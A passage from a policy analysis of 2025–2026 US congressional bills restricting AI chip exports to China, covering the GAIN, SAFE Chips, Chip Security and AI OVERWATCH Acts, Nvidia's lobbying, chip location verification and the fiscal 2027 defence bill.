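The House had left GAIN out of its own version, although Moolenaar had proposed it in September in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025). He tried again on 30 October, the day he praised Trump's trip to Busan. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Export Controls Backed by House After Trump-Xi Talks* (2025) reported that he unveiled a House bill hours after Trump said he had discussed Nvidia's chips with Xi, and that he called it "an America First Chip Policy in action". Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, formally introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) the next day. Its certification was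 nearly the same as the one in Banks's November bill.

House and Senate negotiators now had to agree on one defence bill. Microsoft and Amazon wanted it to include GAIN, which would have protected their access to chips. FDD Action, a hawkish advocacy group, also wanted GAIN included, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association wanted it out. The leading AI developers had a similar interest to the cloud companies, but none had published a formal position on GAIN before the Senate vote. MacKenzie told Transformer that the developers were afraid to, because Nvidia could "move you to the back of the line".

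In November the White House legislative affairs office joined Sacks's campaign. Its officials called lawmakers, including House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, and told them to oppose the bill. By 19 November Axios rated the bill's chances of inclusion "slim to none".

Huang came to Washington on 3 December and met Trump, then Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee. John Kennedy, a Republican member, stayed away, saying that Huang was not an "objective, credible source" on whether to sell chips to China. Warren complained that Huang was lobbying Republicans "in secret", according to *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators* (Brown, 2025). The same day, Bloomberg reported that negotiators had left GAIN out. Its story, reprinted in Transport Topics as *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, credited Nvidia with a lobbying victory but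 did not say who had made the decision.

No public account identifies that person. The White House calls are the best-documented pressure on the negotiators, and they began at least two weeks before Huang's visit, so his meetings that day probably did not decide the outcome. Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* reported that the negotiators were likely to keep another China measure, which restricted American investment in Chinese technology, so they were not avoiding such measures in general.

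### What survived in the H200 rule

Banks later presented the outcome as a partial success. In July 2026, while promoting a successor bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, he claimed that the January rule on the H200 had incorporated GAIN's "core principles" (Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026)).

He was right about one of them. The rule's condition that Chinese sales must not delay American orders is close to GAIN's backlog test, and the rule also has a 50 per cent cap on shipments, which GAIN lacked. But it has no public notice or period of first refusal, so an American company cannot claim chips before they go to China. BIS can also drop the conditions at any time, whereas only Congress could have repealed GAIN.

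### The SAFE Chips Act

On 4 December, the day after the news about GAIN, Ricketts and the Democrat Chris Coons introduced a stricter bill. Republicans Tom Cotton and Dave McCormick and Democrats Jeanne Shaheen and Andy Kim joined them.

The U.S. Senate's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025) would have required a licence to send advanced data-centre chips to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to any company headquartered there, wherever it operated. It would also have ordered the Commerce Department to "deny any application for such a license".

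The sponsors set the limits just above the H20's specifications. The limits included a TPP of 2,400 for all but the least dense chips (the H20 has 2,368) and a memory bandwidth of 4,100 gigabytes per second (the H20 has 4,000). The H200's bandwidth is 4,800, so Nvidia could not have sold it to China.

Ricketts's office announced that the denials would last at least 30 months, but the bill's text sets no end date. After 30 months, Commerce could raise or lower the ceiling if a majority of the End-User Review Committee, a panel of officials from several departments, agreed. Congress would have no veto, but at least 30 days before publishing the change, Commerce would have to brief one committee in each chamber on how the resulting sales would affect Chinese AI companies, China's military and the American lead in computing power.

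Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (2025) described the bill as writing "President Trump's current AI chip limitations" into law, and Cotton used almost the same words. That was accurate on 4 December, when the administration had agreed to license the H20 but no more powerful chip. The description let Republicans restrict the president's choices while appearing to endorse them, much as the GAIN AI Act had.

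The sponsors had reason to hurry, since Bloomberg had reported the day before that the White House was considering exports of the H200. Trump approved them on 8 December. The bill's ceiling was a set of fixed numbers, so it did not rise when his policy changed. The bill had matched his policy for four days but would now have reversed it, so Republicans could no longer vote for it without overruling him.

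Four more senators nevertheless signed on, Banks, Warren, the Republican Dan Sullivan and the Democrat Tim Kaine, bringing the total to five from each party. The bill went to the Banking Committee the day it was introduced, and BillTrack50's *S3374* (2025) recorded no further action as of February 2026.

### The two offers under each bill

The GAIN AI Act would have let the president offer Beijing 100,000 H200s, but he could not have guaranteed delivery. Nvidia would first have had to advertise the chips to Americans, who could have bought some or all of them. Even if Nvidia had enough H200s in stock, an overdue American order for a comparable Blackwell chip could have stopped the sale. China would presumably have offered less in return, because it would have been trading guaranteed rare-earth shipments for whatever chips American customers didn't buy.

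The offer of 100,000 Blackwells would have faced the same test and been less likely to pass, because American demand for those chips is higher. But GAIN did not limit chip performance. If supply had ever caught up with American demand, the president could have let Nvidia sell China its best chip.

SAFE would have ruled out both offers, even if Nvidia had chips to spare. If Congress had passed it in December 2025, Commerce could not have raised the ceiling until June 2028, about seven months before Trump's term ends. From June 2028, the president could have revived either offer if his own officials agreed.

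Until then he could have offered China the H20, but perhaps would not have got much in return. Huang told reporters the day before Ricketts introduced the bill that China would not accept "degraded" chips. Remote access to better chips would have been a more valuable offer. Both bills covered shipping chips but not renting them, so even under SAFE the president could have let Chinese companies use Blackwells in an American-owned data centre in Malaysia.

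## The Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the 2027 defence bill

In May 2025, while the H20 was still banned, Tom Cotton proposed the Chip Security Act, which would have made companies fit exported chips with technology for locating them. This was meant to show whether a chip sold to Malaysia stayed there, which neither the GAIN AI Act nor the SAFE Chips Act would have done. In December 2025 Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review sales to China before they went ahead. A year later Cotton's and Mast's bills were close to becoming law as part of the defence bill for fiscal 2027.

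### Checking where a chip is

Cotton's bill would give the Commerce Department six months to require a "location verification mechanism" on export-controlled advanced chips or products containing them, according to his office's *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries* (2025). Exporters would have to tell BIS if their chips had been diverted or if anyone had tried to tamper with them. Commerce and the Pentagon would spend a year studying other security mechanisms, which Commerce could then make compulsory over the next few years. The two departments would also reassess the technology annually for three years.

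Engineers can check a chip's location by timing its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. The signature shows that the right chip replied, and the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server, because no signal travels faster than light.

Suppose a chip is meant to be in a Malaysian data centre, and a server in Singapore sends it a signal and receives a reply after 10 milliseconds. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to travel both ways, so the chip is at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres away. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and the Chinese mainland is further, so the chip cannot be in either place.

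A slow answer proves much less, because a congested network could delay a reply even from the building next door. A 30-millisecond delay would allow a distance of 3,000 kilometres, far enough to include Shenzhen. Smugglers could not make a distant chip look close by relaying its answers through Malaysia, because the relay would add time. But they could disconnect the chip, or try to extract its key and copy it to a device in the right place. Commerce would still need inspectors to visit data centres whose chips had stopped answering.

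The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill in March 2026, and by December the requirement was looser than Cotton's original. Companies could use either location tracking or inventory monitoring, according to the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين*. Inventory monitoring could mean software that records which chips are running in a data centre. It would probably be cheaper and easier to introduce, but it might depend on the honesty of the data centre's operator, who could be the suspect in a smuggling case.

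Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had objected that tracking technology was untested and might not be feasible. There is also a security risk, because hackers could attack the channel a chip uses to answer outside queries. Foreign customers may fear that Washington could use the same channel to spy on them or switch off their machines. If the checks needed new hardware, companies would have to pay for redesigns that take years.

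Cotton's bill dealt with some of these problems. It directed Commerce to prioritize confidentiality when writing the requirements, and it allowed several years for mechanisms that would have to be built into new generations of chips. It also called for yearly recommendations on making export controls more flexible, and Cotton argued that better security would let American companies sell to more countries. The bill did not require a remote off-switch, although the study could have led to one.

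Nvidia then undercut its own objection about feasibility. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the software can track processors for US government audits. Nvidia can drop this policy when it likes, and the policy covers only some of its customers, but the company evidently thinks that some form of tracking works.

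The Chip Security Act would police chip sales without banning them. Under this bill alone, Commerce could license any chip for China as long as the chip could be tracked.

### Reviewing chip sales like arms sales

Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 19 December 2025, eleven days after Trump approved exports of the H200. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) reported that the first draft covered every chip at least as capable as the H20. Mast modelled the bill on the Arms Export Control Act, which has required presidents since 1976 to notify Congress before major weapons sales.

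By the time his committee voted on 21 January 2026, the bill had two tiers (Khawam 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). The lower tier included the H200. Before licensing the export of any lower-tier chip to China or another "country of concern", Commerce would have to give the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee at least 30 days' notice. Congress could use that time to pass a joint resolution blocking the sale.

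The president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale he wanted. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales under the older law, and none has blocked a sale. Congress gets most of its influence earlier, through a custom the arms law does not require. The State Department shows committees its planned sales in confidence and generally holds a sale back if a committee's chair or senior minority member objects. Unless Commerce adopted a similar custom for chips, the 30-day review would mostly make each sale public and force the administration to defend it.

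In the upper tier, Commerce would have to refuse licences for chips more powerful than the H200, including the best Blackwells, with no exceptions or waivers. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026) reported that the ban would last at least two years.

The drafters also tried to stop Nvidia from designing another chip to fit just under the limits, as it had with the H20. Any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 would fall under the ban if it reached the lower tier's thresholds for processing performance or performance density. The H200 was already on sale, so it stayed in the lower tier. A cut-down Blackwell made for China, like the one Trump had suggested in August 2025, would almost certainly have been illegal to sell there.

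The bill would also have cancelled existing licences for covered chips. It would have frozen new ones until 14 days after the administration sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", so the administration would have controlled how long the freeze lasted.

### The Republican fight in January

Most of the bill's sponsors were Republicans, and so were its loudest critics. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, shared a social media post that called the bill an attack on presidential authority, and commented "Correct." In the days before the committee vote, about a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer and Brad Parscale, posted similar criticisms within two days of each other. Two of the posts contained the same typo, a lowercase L in place of the capital I in "AI".

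Under the bill, Commerce would still approve chip sales to China, and Congress could only block them. Several posts wrongly described the bill as a Democratic scheme that would let Hakeem Jeffries, the House minority leader, approve the sales.

The publication Model Republic found that several of the accounts had ties to Influenceable, a public relations firm that had run undisclosed paid political campaigns before. It did not say who had paid for this one. Mast blamed Nvidia and its "paid minions". Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the bill, but Nvidia has not confirmed any connection to the posts.

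Sacks's complaint raised a constitutional question, because presidents have wide powers in foreign affairs. Khawam replies that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and that the president controls exports only because Congress has delegated that power to him. There is a close precedent for Congress taking some of it back. In the defence bill for fiscal 1999, it moved control of commercial satellite exports from Commerce to the State Department after concerns about technology reaching China.

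The Foundation for Defense of Democracies and American Compass, both conservative groups, backed Mast. Some AI developers also supported restrictions on national security grounds. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared selling chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Developers like Anthropic also had a commercial interest, because they compete with Chinese companies that would use the chips. The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present, so the social media campaign did not split the committee's Republicans.

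### Banks's version and the defence bill

Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren took up the bill in the Senate. In mid-July 2026 it went into the manager's amendment to the Senate defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. The Senate text cut the ban on Blackwell-class chips from two years to 18 months, according to a news report that Banks reposted (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Tech*, 2026).

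The MATCH Act would push American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, chiefly by ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Washington would negotiate with those allies for up to 150 days, according to Faisal, before imposing its own controls on foreign companies. Those companies would also need American permission to service restricted machines already in China.

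According to Senator Jim Banks, before approving exports of less advanced chips such as the H200, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not undermine American supply or divert the world's chipmaking capacity. It would also have to certify that they would not violate existing controls on users and uses, or help unauthorised parties get remote access. Commerce would have to license each export individually.

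Banks said his bill put the president's own policy into law. The sponsors of the SAFE Chips Act had said the same of theirs, but Banks's claim was easier to defend because his bill allowed H200 sales under conditions and banned only chips that the administration was already keeping from China.

The bills were still far from becoming law in July. Senate Democrats voted against opening debate on the defence bill because of its cost and their opposition to the war with Iran. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). Beijing had already attacked the three chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

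The bill's language on remote access later became more important. By December the bill included provisions, backed by the Republican senator Dave McCormick, to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in data centres abroad. BIS had restricted such rentals in November, but it could withdraw that rule at any time, which it could not do with a law.

### Megaspeed and Huang's testimony

The investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, became a political scandal in November. In an interview excerpted in the Select Committee on the CCP's *ICYMI* (2026), Moolenaar said the company had obtained more than $12 billion worth of high-end chips. Investigators were examining whether it had smuggled them into China. Moolenaar also alleged that Megaspeed was working with Alibaba, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company, and asked why Commerce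 had not blacklisted Megaspeed.

The US Commerce Department has investigated whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that buys Nvidia chips, helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Nvidia has said it found no evidence that the chips were diverted.

House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 12 November that a consensus was growing in Congress for limits on chip exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The three bills had been in the Senate's package since July, before the scandal made them harder to oppose.

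Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He said he now believed that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, but insisted that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He said Nvidia sells its chips to companies that build them into computers, which makes the supply chain "very complicated" (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*, 2026).

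His explanation is a good argument for the Chip Security Act. If a chip passes through several companies before anyone uses it, Nvidia cannot tell from its sales records where the chip ended up, but a check built into the chip might show this. His testimony gives less support to the AI OVERWATCH Act's review of licences, because the review would not catch smugglers who never apply for one.

Huang also told the committee that the most advanced chips should go to American companies. Banks reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against GAIN, which would have put American buyers first. Huang replied that he did not know the details of that bill.

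Shortly before the hearing began, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, agreed to include the three measures in the defence bill. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), reported that this was the first time he had signalled support for them. Al-Eqtisadiah reported that leaders of both chambers had already approved the measures with only minor changes, and that only Scott's consent was still needed. As of 4 December, negotiators had not published the final text and neither chamber had voted on it. The negotiators expected to release the text within days, but the White House often presses for changes at this stage.

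### The case against a new law

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw no need for legislation. "The proper chip restrictions are in place," he said in a television interview after returning from Asia with Trump, and he added that the government had curtailed remote access (PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026)). Trump has repeatedly said that China should not have Nvidia's Blackwell chips or its newer Vera Rubin chips. While Huang was testifying, Trump wrote that the federal investigation of Nvidia should be "strong, tough, and concise", and that Huang should be free to carry on if it found nothing important.

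A law that repeats the current rules would stop the administration from changing them, which is why the hawks want it. Moolenaar said that companies needed certainty and that only acts of Congress could keep a policy in place from one administration to the next. Trump's reversal on the H20 suggests that a policy may not last even within one administration.

Others, including the former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt, wanted a defence bill without the chip measures. He argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the measures would harm the American AI chip industry. A more general objection is that chips change faster than laws. Congress gave the executive control over exports partly because the decisions are detailed and often urgent, and a threshold that makes sense in 2026 could be badly out of date by 2028. The 18-month limit on the Blackwell ban partly addresses this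 objection.

The immediate cost to Nvidia would be small. It does not sell Blackwells in China now, and it has told investors to expect no revenue from the country, although it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in the three months to October. It has also stopped selling the H200s it had licences for. But the company would lose the chance to sell Blackwells there if Trump changed his mind.

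### What the president could still offer

The Chip Security Act would still let the president make either hypothetical offer, licensing 100,000 H200s or 100,000 Blackwells for China in return for guaranteed rare-earth shipments, provided that the chips carried an approved means of tracking.

Beijing might value them less, however. In 2025 it told Chinese companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns, and a legal requirement for chips to report to Washington would give it stronger grounds to object. Timing checks from a server in Singapore could not distinguish one Chinese data centre from another, so the United States would need trusted servers inside China, which would require Beijing's permission. Inventory monitoring would avoid that problem but would rely on the Chinese buyer's cooperation.

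The AI OVERWATCH Act would rule out the Blackwell offer for at least 18 months. If Trump signed it in December 2026 and the period began then, the ban would last until June 2028, the same month Commerce could first have raised the SAFE Chips ceiling. Trump could then revive the offer, unless Congress had extended the ban.

The H200 offer would survive, with more work and some delay. Commerce would have to certify the sale to Congress and then wait for the 30-day review to end. The promise not to divert chipmaking capacity could be hard to make during a memory shortage, but the administration itself would decide whether the sale met that condition, whereas GAIN required the seller to certify that no American orders were waiting. Trump could promise Beijing the licences with some confidence because he could veto any resolution against the sale. He would also have to persuade Nvidia to start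 selling the H200 again.

The AI OVERWATCH Act's remote-access provisions are also meant to stop Chinese companies from renting Blackwells abroad, which SAFE would have allowed. The H200 would therefore probably be the best chip he could offer, for sale or rent, before June 2028.
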